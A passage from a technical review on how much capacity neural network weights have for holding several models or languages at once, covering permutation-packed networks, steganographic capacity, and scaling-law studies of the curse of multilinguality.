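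Some rearrangements of a network's weights don't change its output, such as swapping neurons within a layer and moving the next layer's weights to match. But 64 neurons have only 64! arrangements, or about 296 bits, a tiny part of the 506,000 bits. Rotations can account for more. In *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) studied language models pruned in a way that lets certain groups of weights rotate together without affecting the output. Leaving out the redundant information about these rotations shortened the stored models by 3% to 5%. Almost all reorderings of individual weights, however, change how the network behaves.

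A short secret contains far too little information to describe a model. A 256-bit secret can select one of 2^256 orders, while the single layer above has about 2^506,000 possible orders. Even if someone tried a million secrets and kept the best one, the choice would add only about 20 bits of information about the task. What the second network has learned must therefore come from training the shared weights, apart from any small parts it doesn't share, such as its normalisation numbers. This is why the experiments with arbitrary orders measure the capacity of the weights, unlike the control experiment.

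Guo and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some reordering of a network performs well on a given task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof concerns the worst case and does not establish how hard the question is for typical trained networks. The control experiment shows that the existence of such a reordering would not prove that anyone had trained a second model into the weights.

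### Measurements in language models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with several full language models in one set of weights. Some later work measures other kinds of spare room, such as unused precision, rather than learned capacity. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) found that overwriting more than half the bits of each weight did not reduce accuracy in a wide range of models.

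*Hufu* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a system for marking who owns a model, comes closest to repeating the method. It trains a second function into a transformer under a secret reordering. After fine-tuning, the marked versions of BERT and GPT-2 performed almost exactly like the originals. No score fell by more than 0.22 points on classifying film reviews, answering questions about a text or choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation, and most scores rose slightly. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 30.08 to 30.14. However, the second function only has to produce one fixed list of 256 numbers, whatever the input, so it needs much less capacity than a second language model would.

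A different kind of experiment comes closer to measuring the cost of holding two language models. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on English web text written in several separate vocabularies, so that the word "apple" has a different token in each. The model starts with no information that these tokens mean the same thing. With two vocabularies, it has to learn English twice unless it learns which tokens correspond.

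A model with 14.7 million weights reached a loss of 3.932 with one vocabulary. Its loss was 0.154 higher with two vocabularies and 0.310 higher with four, equivalent to increases in perplexity of 17% and 36%. In a model 67 times larger, with about a billion weights, a second vocabulary raised the loss by about the same amount, 0.15, and using eight vocabularies raised it by 0.35 to 0.44. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

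The models with two vocabularies were trained on only half as much text in each, but this does not seem to explain why they learned more slowly. When Howe and Wingate filled the second vocabulary with random tokens, the model learned English as fast as one trained on English alone. When the second vocabulary held Russian or more English, the model fell behind. Random tokens give the model little to learn, so they take up little of its capacity. By the same reasoning, the performance lost by packing in another model should depend on how much that model has to learn, and not simply on how often its data appears in training.

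The experiment is an imperfect measure of packing for two reasons. First, each vocabulary has its own tables for reading and producing tokens. In the smaller model, these add about 8.4 million weights per vocabulary, more than the 6.3 million in the layers that all the vocabularies share. A comparison at equal total size would probably show a larger increase in loss. Second, Howe and Wingate do not convert the increase in loss into a share of the weights, so their results cannot confirm or refute the 1/*K* rule for language models.

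The drop in performance was also avoidable. When Howe and Wingate gave matching words in all vocabularies the same starting values, the model learned as well as one with a single vocabulary. They could also add vocabularies to a trained model by copying its token tables. The loss jumped at first but recovered within 2% of the original training time. Evidently, the weights could support a shared solution that ordinary training had failed to find. This remedy requires the vocabularies to encode the same language, so it would not help two models that had nothing in common.

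In another experiment, a model with 35 million weights learned facts about 15,000 invented people. It recalled 83.8% of the facts in biographies when it trained on biographies alone. When it also learned the same facts as questions and answers, recall from biographies fell to 51.5% with separate vocabularies for the two formats and to 18.8% with a shared one. It answered nearly all the questions correctly in both cases. Separate vocabularies thus reduced the interference, though they also gave the model extra weights.

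A lack of storage probably doesn't fully explain the fall, which Howe and Wingate attribute to competition for limited capacity. If the facts take about 50 bits per person, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, they total 0.75 million bits, while the model could hold about 70 million bits at 2 bits per weight. The two formats probably interfered with each other during training, long before the weights were full.

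The two experiments also differ in what selects the model. In Howe and Wingate's models, the input selects it, because each token belongs to only one vocabulary. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the second network runs only when someone puts the weights into the other order, which no input can do. In their normal order, the weights do no better on the second network's task than an untrained network would.

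## How much performance each added language costs

A language model needs about 18% more parameters and 66% more training text in total to handle twice as many languages equally well. Developers could train a separate model for each language, but many put dozens or hundreds of languages into one set of weights. Multilingual models are therefore a large natural test of packing. They need no masks or keys to select a language, because a passage in Hindi already shows that the next word should be in Hindi.

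Languages share much of their content, unlike most packed models. Arithmetic and facts about the world are the same in Hindi and French, so some weights can serve both languages, and text in one can help the model learn the other. Experiments therefore measure the interference that remains after this help, and packing unrelated models together would probably reduce performance more. In this section, capacity means the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given loss in each language.

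### Origin of the term

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for the loss of performance per language when a model of fixed size learns more languages. They trained models to fill in hidden words in 7 to 100 languages, then tested how accurately the models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all the languages tested. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

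Part of this fall may have come from training, because each language's share of the examples shrank as Conneau and colleagues added others. But model size clearly mattered, since a model with 30 languages matched the one with 7 when they widened its layers from 768 to 960 neurons. A model with 100 languages and 1,152 neurons per layer still did worse, which they attributed to dividing a fixed list of 150,000 tokens among so many languages. Their final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters and covered 100 languages, and did about as well on English tests as RoBERTa, which was trained only on English.

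### Controlled runs with small models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, kept the amount of text in the target language fixed to separate the effect of adding languages from that of having less text. They trained more than 10,000 models for 252 languages. Each model got 1 million to 1 billion tokens in one target language. Some models were trained only on that language, while others also got 10 million to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages, either the most similar to the target or the least similar.

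Chang and colleagues measured each result by how much target-language text a single-language model of the same size would need to do equally well. In their largest models, which had about 46 million parameters, adding similar languages to a target language with only a million tokens was equivalent to adding 33% more target-language text. Adding dissimilar languages was equivalent to adding 22% more. In the smallest models, which had about 9 million parameters, the best gain was equivalent to 12% more text.

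Adding other languages always hurt performance in languages that had a billion tokens of their own. With a billion tokens of other languages added, the largest models did only as well as models trained on 370 million tokens of the target language alone, which is equivalent to removing 63% of its text. In the smallest models, the loss was equivalent to removing 88%. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, although they had helped more when the target language had little text.

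The same added text can therefore help or harm performance, depending on how much the model could already learn from the target language. Performance dropped less in larger models, so these percentages probably overstate the drop in current models, which have billions of parameters.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the measurements to much larger models. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using web text in more than 400 languages, and measured the loss in 48 of those languages. They trained about 280 models on one language each, 240 on two and 120 on larger mixtures. In the remaining experiments, they continued training a multilingual model on a single language.

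The two-language runs show how much one language helps or harms another. Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language with one that got half its text in the target language and half in another. Both had two billion parameters. The transfer score is

2 − (total tokens the two-language model needs to reach the same loss) / (42 billion)

If the other language makes no difference, the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −1 if it needs 126 billion.

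Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. Pairs that shared a script scored much better than other pairs, but their average was still negative (−0.23, compared with −0.39). Across all pairs, how much one language helped another hardly predicted how much it was helped in return, although closely related languages usually helped each other about equally. Larger models had better scores, and the improvement was greatest for pairs that interfered with each other in small models.

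Longpre and colleagues measured the scores directly for fewer than 100 of the 1,444 combinations of languages and predicted the rest from how fine-tuning on one language changed the loss in another. In cross-validation, these predictions explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

### A scaling law for the number of languages

Scores for pairs cannot show what happens when dozens of languages share a model. Longpre and colleagues therefore trained about 120 models on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each language in a mixture. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and its training data:

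*L*(*K*, *N*, *D*ₜ) = *L*_∞ + *A* · *K*^φ/*N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ/*D*ₜ^β

Here, *L* is the loss in one language, *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D*ₜ is the number of training tokens in that language. *L*_∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. With one language, *K*^φ and *K*^ψ both equal 1, which leaves a standard scaling law.

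The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Doubling the number of languages multiplies the size term by 2^0.11, or about 1.08, and the text term by 2^−0.04, or about 0.97. The positive φ means a model of fixed size does worse as languages are added. The negative ψ means each language needs slightly less text of its own, because text in the other languages partly substitutes for it. With 50 languages instead of one, the size term is 54% larger and the text term is 14% smaller.

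The law also gives how much model size and text per language must change to add languages without raising the loss. If the number of languages *K* doubles and the number of parameters grows by a factor *s*, the size term stays the same when 2^φ/*s*^α = 1, so *s* must be 2^(φ/α). By the same reasoning, the text per language must change by a factor of 2^(ψ/β). If the original model's balance of size and text already minimized computation for its loss, these changes also require the least computation.

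In *ATLAS*, a summary of the same study, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) put the two factors for doubling the number of languages at 1.18 for parameters and 0.83 for text per language, so total text grows by a factor of 1.66. For four times as many languages, the full study gives 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text.

For example, suppose a model with a billion parameters has learned ten languages from 100 billion tokens, and its owner wants to add ten more. The owner can train one larger model for all 20 or a second model for the new ten:

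| | Original model, 10 languages | One model, 20 languages | Two models, 10 languages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.18 billion | 2 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 166 billion | 200 billion |
| Training computation | 1 | 1.96 | 2 |

Sharing the weights saves 41% of the storage but only about 2% of the training computation. It also increases the computation needed to run the model by about 18%, because every token passes through all the parameters, whatever its language.

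### How much of the weights the languages share

The ratio φ/α gives a rough measure of sharing. If *K* languages split the weights evenly and shared nothing, each would have *N*/*K* parameters. The size term would then be

*A*/(*N*/*K*)^α = *A* · *K*^α/*N*^α

so φ would equal α. If every language could use all the weights without interference, the number of languages would not affect the size term, and φ would be 0. Between these extremes, each language performs as if it had a model of its own with *N*/*K*^(φ/α) parameters.

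Some translation models perform almost as if each language had an equal share of the parameters. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at a time. They used so much text that model size was the main limit on performance. When a model was trained equally on translating from English into German and into Chinese, it handled each language about as well as a separate model with half the parameters would have. Replacing Chinese with French, which is closer to German, made little difference.

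The split was less strict for languages with a small share of the training. With 5% of the training, German did as well as in a separate model with more than 15% of the parameters. Models that translated into English shared much more, and the corresponding figure for them was over 30%. Fernandes and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models wrote only one language or because the ability to read several languages is easier to share.

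Longpre and colleagues do not state α for their law with *K* languages, but their growth figures imply the ratio. Since 2^(φ/α) = 1.18,

φ/α = ln 1.18 / ln 2 ≈ 0.24

The figure for four times as many languages gives the same result, because ln 1.4 / ln 4 is also about 0.24. With φ = 0.11, α must be about 0.46. The table shows the size, as a percentage of the shared model, that a separate model for each language would need to reach the same size term.

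| Languages | No sharing (φ/α = 1) | Fitted law (φ/α = 0.24) | Full sharing (φ/α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 58% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 39% | 100% |

By this measure, the languages are much closer to sharing all of the model's parameters than to splitting them evenly. The increase in parameters needed to keep the size term the same also shrinks with each added language, from 18% for the second to 2.3% for the eleventh and 0.5% for the fifty-first.

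Under the fitted law, fifty languages need about 2.6 times as many parameters as one. If each language needed a separate block of weights in addition to a common core, every added language would increase the total by the same amount. Supposing the second language added 18%, fifty languages would need almost ten times as many parameters as one. The ratio therefore does not mean that 24% of the weights belong to individual languages and 76% are common to all.

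A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove that the saving comes from shared content. The comparison with hashed networks suggested that a packed network can do better than an ordinary network the size of its share of the weights, even without using the other networks' features. So unrelated models could also have a ratio below 1.

The value of 0.24 is uncertain as well, because α varies widely between fits. In Longpre and colleagues' other fits for English, α was 0.41 for models with an English vocabulary trained only on English, 0.63 with a multilingual vocabulary, and 0.16 when the training text was also multilingual. The smallest models may distort the estimate too, because their parameter count *N* consists mostly of vocabulary rather than computing layers. Going by the published dimensions, the table of tokens takes up 91% of the parameters in the smallest model and less than 3% in the largest.

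### Testing the law on new runs

The law with *K* languages explains at least 87% of the variation in loss among the runs used to fit it, but this does not show how well it predicts new runs. Longpre and colleagues' main tests on held-out runs are of a second law, which does not contain *K*. That law replaces *D*ₜ with an effective amount of text, in which tokens from other languages are weighted by how much they help and repeated text counts for less than new text.

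The table compares this second law with an earlier one designed for a single body of text. The measure is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Runs held out | Earlier law | Second law |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Largest models | −0.99 | 0.89 |
| Most training text | 0.72 | 0.96 |
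| New mixtures of languages | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The second law predicts performance well for larger models and fairly well for new mixtures. These results support the idea that text in one language can substitute for text in another, but they do not test φ.

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the law with *K* languages. They trained 64 models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, with 93 million to 590 million parameters used per token. They then refitted several laws to part of the results and used them to predict the rest. The table gives the typical error in the predicted loss.

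| Law | Largest models | 200 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' law with *K* languages | 0.071 | 0.631 |
| Longpre and colleagues' second law | 0.071 | 0.102 |
| Standard law that ignores other languages | 0.071 | 0.102 |
| Dag and colleagues' own law | 0.029 | 0.045 |

For larger models, the law with *K* languages did no better than one that ignores the other languages. For 200 languages, its typical error was six times as large, enough to make a perplexity estimate wrong by a factor of almost two.

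The way Dag and colleagues fitted the laws may explain much of this failure. They fitted some of the earlier laws separately for each language. With the 200-language models held out, 38 of the 50 test languages had appeared only in the 50-language mixture. If the researchers also fitted this law separately for each language, they could not have estimated how loss changes with *K* for those 38.

Dag and colleagues' law also uses *K*^φ and *K*^ψ, but with the same exponents for all languages. In an earlier version, adding terms for the number of languages lowered the error at 200 languages from 0.064 to 0.045. So the form of Longpre and colleagues' law may be sound, but their values of φ and ψ are best treated as describing only mixtures with up to 50 languages.

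### Measured costs up to 200 languages

Dag and colleagues also measured the drop in performance directly, by comparing the loss in the same languages after training on the same amount of text in each. The table gives averages for their ordinary models. Performance dropped less in models that add weights without adding much computation.

| Change in number of languages | Languages compared | Rise in loss | Rise in perplexity |
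|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | English | 0.108 | 11% |
| 12 to 50 | The original 12 | 0.023 | 2.4% |
| 50 to 200 | The original 50 | 0.036 | 3.7% |
| 12 to 200 | The original 12 | 0.080 | 8.3% |

In the last comparison, each of the 188 added languages raised the loss in the original 12 by an average of about 0.0004. The first 11 additions raised the loss in English by far more per language, though this comparison covers a narrower range of training lengths. Even so, all 11 real languages together raised it by less than the roughly 0.15 that a second English vocabulary added in Howe and Wingate's experiment, although that experiment did not hold the amount of text per vocabulary constant.

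The cost depends on how long training lasts. In Dag and colleagues' largest models, training on 200 languages instead of 12 lowered the loss in the original 12 at first but raised it later. Longpre and colleagues' formula implies the same pattern, because help from other languages reduces the text term, which shrinks as training continues, while the size term stays the same. They found a similar reversal when they compared further training of a multilingual model on one language with training a new model on that language alone. In models with two billion parameters, the multilingual model did better at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens.

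Individual languages can also get worse even when the average doesn't. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and trained it with 1.92 times the computation. This brought the average loss on the original 50 back to its earlier level, but 32 of them were still worse than before. With 2.32 times the computation, all 50 did at least as well as before.

Adding languages lowers performance even in *pixel language models*, which read text as images and so have no shared list of tokens. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), performance in four languages fell on all five tests as the number of languages grew, even though the text and computation for each language stayed the same. Adding languages in a familiar script lowered performance about as much as adding languages in new scripts. A larger model more than recovered the losses.

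Part of the performance loss could, in principle, grow much more slowly than the fitted law suggests. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. The proof covers how representations are arranged, not how many parameters a model needs to compute them or to store knowledge. In the paper's experiments, quality still fell as the number of languages grew, and the size of the drop depended on the data, the computation and the method of testing.

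## Why added languages cost performance

Adding languages lowers performance in small and medium-sized models even when each language gets as much training as before, and extra weights remove most of the loss. Longpre and colleagues' scaling law describes this cost but does not explain it. There are three main explanations:

- **Exposure.** Each language gets a smaller share of the training.
- **Capacity.** The model has too few weights for everything it has to learn.
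- **Conflict.** Two languages need different values from the same weights.

If exposure is the cause, the performance loss should disappear when each language gets as many examples as before. If capacity is the cause, a larger model should lose less from the same training. In this section, capacity means the number of weights a model stores, whether or not it uses them all on every input. If conflict is the cause, the loss should depend on which languages share the weights, even if model size and exposure stay the same. Conflict is hard to distinguish from limited capacity because adding weights can fix both. For example, if one task needs a weight to be 2 and another needs it to be −1, a second weight lets each task have its own value.

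### A small model with capped data

In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained models with 1.49 million weights to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words. Each of the 390 training runs used between one and 12 datasets, and each dataset covered a different language or mixture of two languages. The score measures improvement over copying the input, with 0 meaning no improvement and 1 meaning perfect output. If copying gets 90% of words right and the model gets 93%, the score is 0.3.

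For ten of the languages, the average score was 0.312 when the model learned one language, 0.316 with two and 0.191 with all 12, about 40% below the peak. The English score fell from 0.384 alone to 0.088. When Rahbar capped the total training data, so that a model with 12 languages got no more than a model with one, the average score fell by about 52%.

Rahbar concludes that the amount of data does not explain the decline. But if less exposure to each language were the cause, the cap should make the decline steeper, because it cuts each language's data to about a twelfth. Exposure probably fell even without the cap, because every run was limited to 8,000 steps of 256 words each. That is enough for about 125 passes through the Danish data alone, but only seven through all 12 datasets. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of fewer weights per language, less exposure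 and interference.

Spanish and Italian showed the opposite pattern. The model damaged more words than it repaired in both languages, and it did worst when it learned them alone. Their datasets contain only about 550 and 920 words that need changing, while every other dataset has at least 1,500. Training on other languages can evidently help when a language has too few examples of its own, as Chang and colleagues also found.

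### Equal training for each language

Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) ran a better test of exposure in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*. They trained models with about 277 million weights on 13, 30, 60 or 75 languages. In one series, every model trained for 125,000 steps, so each language got fewer examples as the number of languages grew. In the other, models with more languages trained for longer, up to 269,000 steps, to keep the number of examples in the original 13 languages the same. Performance fell as languages were added in both series, so reduced exposure cannot be the only cause.

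The amount of text a model sees in each language can still account for much of the lost performance in larger models. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion weights on 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about 40% worsened the loss in the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, the other languages did about as well even when English made up 60% of the total. The harm in the first case therefore came from reducing the text in the other languages rather than from English itself.

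Foroutan and colleagues also tried introducing the languages in stages. Each new group temporarily raised the loss in the languages already learned, but the final average loss in the non-English languages was about the same as when training included all of them from the start. English did better in some of these runs, mainly because they included more English tokens.

### More weights with the same training

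Dag and colleagues tested capacity while keeping the number of training tokens per language the same. They compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small trained component, the router, sends each token to one expert per layer. Adding experts therefore increases the number of stored weights but barely changes the computation per token. The table shows how much the loss rose, after languages were added, in the languages that both training mixtures contained. Negative values mean that adding languages helped.

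| Change in number of languages | Ordinary model | 4 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| 12 to 50 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.007 | −0.003 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.036 | 0.019 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| 12 to 200 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts, the drop in performance from going from 12 languages to 200 was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model. In three sets of runs with different random seeds, it was 84%, 83% and 66% smaller. With two other choices of the original 12 languages, it was at least 77% smaller. Enlarging the ordinary model also reduced the drop. These results strongly support the capacity explanation, although experts may also reduce conflict by letting the router separate languages that need different weights.

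Adding experts takes a lot of storage. With 32 experts, a model that uses 190 million weights per token has to store 2.2 billion. The benefit also did not carry over to every test. On two tests of choosing a sensible continuation of a text, experts improved accuracy less with 200 languages than with 12.

The number of weights a model needs depends on how much it has to learn. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into Spanish and four other languages. Spanish accounted for 15.2 million of about 75 million sentence pairs. The models with 11 million or 44 million weights translated into Spanish much worse than models trained only on Spanish, while those with 176 million did about as well and those with 704 million did clearly better. Spanish made up the same small share of the training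 at every size, so low exposure alone cannot explain the losses in the small models.

When Shaham and colleagues used a quarter as much text in every language, a model with a quarter of the weights showed nearly the same pattern as the larger model trained on all the text. The other languages began to harm performance on Spanish at the same proportion of the data in both cases. The ratio of weights to training data therefore seems to matter more than the number of weights alone.

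The amount of text in other languages mattered more than the number of languages. Dividing a fixed amount of that text among four or 14 languages instead of one slightly helped Spanish when it had little data, but the effect mostly disappeared with more Spanish data or a larger model.

### Evidence of conflict

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for conflict directly in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* by training small models, each on English and one other language. Every ten steps, they compared the weight changes computed from each language's examples. Sometimes these changes pointed in opposing directions, so a step that helped one language would hurt the other. They also learned a mask for each language over the trained weights and found groups of weights that mattered for one language but not the other.

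Giving each language some weights of its own recovered most of the loss. Across six languages, the average score for finding names in text was 86.9 for single-language models and 84.7 for two-language models. The two-language score rose to 86.5 when each language had its own feed-forward layers, which process each token independently, but only to 84.8 when each had its own attention layers. Sharing the feed-forward layers was therefore harmful, but the result does not show whether the languages conflicted or the model lacked capacity, because the separate layers also gave it more weights.

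Separate layers made it harder for a model to apply what it learned in one language to another. Researchers often fine-tune a multilingual model on a task in English and then use it in another language without further training. In this test, the average score for finding names in text fell from 57.4 with fully shared weights to 13.8 with separate feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues got better results by keeping the main layers shared and adding a small layer for each language, trained specifically to help the shared layers work well in both languages. The model scored 86.1 within each language and 61.5 across languages. Adding the same kind of layer with ordinary training barely helped, so how the shared weights were trained mattered as well as the number of weights.

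If conflict between languages is important, some pairs should show more harm than others. In *Interference Matrix* (2025), Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models on every pair of 83 languages. Adding a second language raised the loss in every case except one, in which Croatian slightly helped Bosnian. Some of this harm probably came from less exposure to each language, because one-language and two-language models both trained for 10,000 steps.

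Training the same language with different partner languages and comparing the results gives better evidence of conflict. Languages that shared a script harmed each other less, while belonging to the same language family made no clear difference. The harm was often one-sided. Welsh, for example, did little harm to other languages but was easily harmed by them.

The same pattern appeared in 24-layer models, but the choice of partner explained only part of the loss. On a test of recognising what a user wants, a model trained only on Greek scored 45.8%. The average fell to 42.7% with partners predicted to be mild, based on the small models' results, and to 40.2% with partners predicted to be harmful. On one of two Dutch tests, the corresponding scores were 48.0%, 40.7% and 40.0%, so the loss was nearly as large with the partners predicted to be mild. Shaham and colleagues also found that French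 and Chinese had similar effects on Spanish when there was plenty of Spanish text.

### Giving languages weights of their own

Pfeiffer and colleagues gave each language a small module in every layer, totaling 7 million weights per language, while all languages shared another 270 million. In the comparison model, all languages used the same module, so both models performed the same amount of computation on each input. With separate modules, performance no longer fell as the number of languages grew, and even improved slightly. With 60 languages, separate modules raised average scores by 4.0 points for finding names and by 1.0 to 2.5 points on three tests of understanding text.

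The model with 60 modules stores about 690 million weights, so this experiment also changes both capacity and conflict. But the timing of the extra weights mattered. When Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a fully shared model first and added a module for each language afterwards, performance still fell as the number of languages grew. The initial training had apparently produced a compromise in the shared weights that a small module could not undo.

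New modules can be used to add languages to a finished model if training prepared the shared weights for it. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a model with separate modules, then froze the shared weights and trained only a new module and token table for each added language. When judging how two sentences relate, the model did about as well in the added languages as a model trained on them from the start.

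Languages can be separated more thoroughly by giving each group its own model. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) started from a multilingual model with 1.7 billion weights. One copy was trained further on 10.5 billion tokens from all 16 languages. Eight other copies divided the same total number of tokens among them, each training on a pair of similar languages. Here, an expert is a complete model rather than a block within a layer.

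Average perplexity was 12.97 for the single model and 12.19 for the eight experts. With twice as much training, the figures were 12.68 and 11.77, so the gap widened from 6% to 7%. All 16 languages benefited. Every expert got an equal share of the training, so part of the gain may have come from some languages getting more text than they did in the single model. The eight experts also take up eight times as much storage.

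When Blevins and colleagues trained 16 experts, each on one language, perplexity was worse than with eight experts in every language except Swahili, which had shared its expert with the unrelated Vietnamese. Some languages even did worse than in the single model. Related languages can therefore help each other more than they interfere, even when separate models are available.

### Room in the embedding space

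Inside a language model, an embedding is a vector that represents a word or text. A natural concern is that the embedding space runs out of dimensions as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* proves that this need not happen. Its proof requires an embedding space to meet three conditions:

1. Within each language, concepts have the same order of similarity as in a good reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", the German "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "bellen".
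2. A word is closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, in any language.
3. Different words always stay at least a fixed distance apart.

The proof builds such a space by concatenating two vectors, one for the concept and one for the language. If both have the same norm, the similarity of two words is the average of their concept similarity and their language similarity. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a concept similarity of 0.5, and English and German have a language similarity of 0.8. "Dog" then has a similarity of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 to "Hund", (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 to "cat" and (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 to "Katze". The translation is closest, as condition 2 requires. Within one language, the language similarity is 1, so it does not change how concepts rank by similarity.

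Each language needs its own vector, similar enough to the others to keep translations close but different enough to keep the words distinct. The number of vectors that can meet both requirements grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. No arrangement can do better than logarithmic growth, because the translations of each concept must stay a fixed distance apart.

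The proof assumes that all languages share the same concepts, and it does not count the weights needed to connect words to those concepts. Roughly, matching 50,000 words to 50,000 meanings takes about 16 bits per word, or 0.8 million bits per language. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, that is about 0.4 million weights per language, or 40 million for 100 languages. This is almost as many as Chang and colleagues' largest models had, but only about 1.3% of a model with 3 billion weights. Related words would reduce the total, while grammar and local knowledge would increase it.

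Training conditions are another reason quality falls in practice. The paper containing the proof reports experiments on four-layer models trained on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of conditions. The combinations differed in whether the total amount of text grew with the number of languages, how the text was divided among languages, and whether all the languages or only the original ten were tested. Every measure of quality got worse in four combinations. In the other four, where the tested languages generally kept a large amount of text, at least one measure stayed stable or improved. In these small models, the amount of text the model sees in each language therefore accounts for much of the damage to the embedding space.

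*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) reports another cost that has little to do with the number of dimensions. The study tested 24 small English, Spanish and multilingual models on words with several senses, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Multilingual models matched human judgments less well than single-language models of similar size. Their embeddings were less spread out, but this explained little of the difference in performance. The number of tokens per word was a much better predictor. A multilingual model has to divide its list of tokens among many languages, so it splits more words into pieces. The evidence is correlational, so the extra splitting may not have caused the errors.

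### Large models with little or no loss

Some recent studies of larger models find that adding languages barely reduces performance. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to the available text, the English loss was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 languages. When they gave rare languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

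The added languages are the rarest, so under proportional sampling they contribute little text and give the model little more to learn. The stable result with 400 languages is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When rare languages got larger shares, English did slightly worse despite getting the same amount of training. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to noisy text in rare languages. English may also have lost some help from related languages such as German and French, whose share of the training fell.

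Later training can also add languages with little loss of accuracy. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models on mathematics and on making requests to other software. Adding languages usually improved accuracy or left it unchanged. Accuracy clearly declined only in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, when it learned to make software requests in more than four or five languages. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights did not decline on the same task. But all the models had learned many languages before fine-tuning, so these results show the effect of adding a task in several languages, not of learning the languages.

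### Which explanation fits at which size

When there is plenty of training text, the best-supported explanation for why added languages reduce performance in models with up to about 50 million weights is that the models have too little capacity. Shaham and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they found that larger models trained on the same mixture of languages did not have the same losses. Training less on each language can add to the losses, and conflict between particular languages is easiest to detect in these small models.

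In models with about 100 million to 700 million weights, adding languages lowers performance even when each language gets equal training, and adding weights removes most of the loss. This again suggests that limited capacity is a better explanation than reduced exposure to each language. Conflict between languages probably contributes too, since modules help only if they are present while the shared weights are learning, but no experiment has measured its effect separately.

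In models with 1 billion to 3 billion weights, dividing the training text among languages explains most of the losses Foroutan and colleagues observed. Capacity may still matter, since Blevins and colleagues improved on a 1.7-billion-weight model by using several experts. Howe and Wingate's experiment with several English vocabularies also suggests that ordinary training can fail to share weights well at this size.

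These boundaries depend on the amount of training. In Dag and colleagues' largest models, added languages hurt performance only later in training, and using 32 experts delayed the harm until the model had used about 2.7 times as much computation. A much larger model could therefore show the same losses if it trained on enough text to use up its extra capacity.

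## Language models trained to behave in two ways

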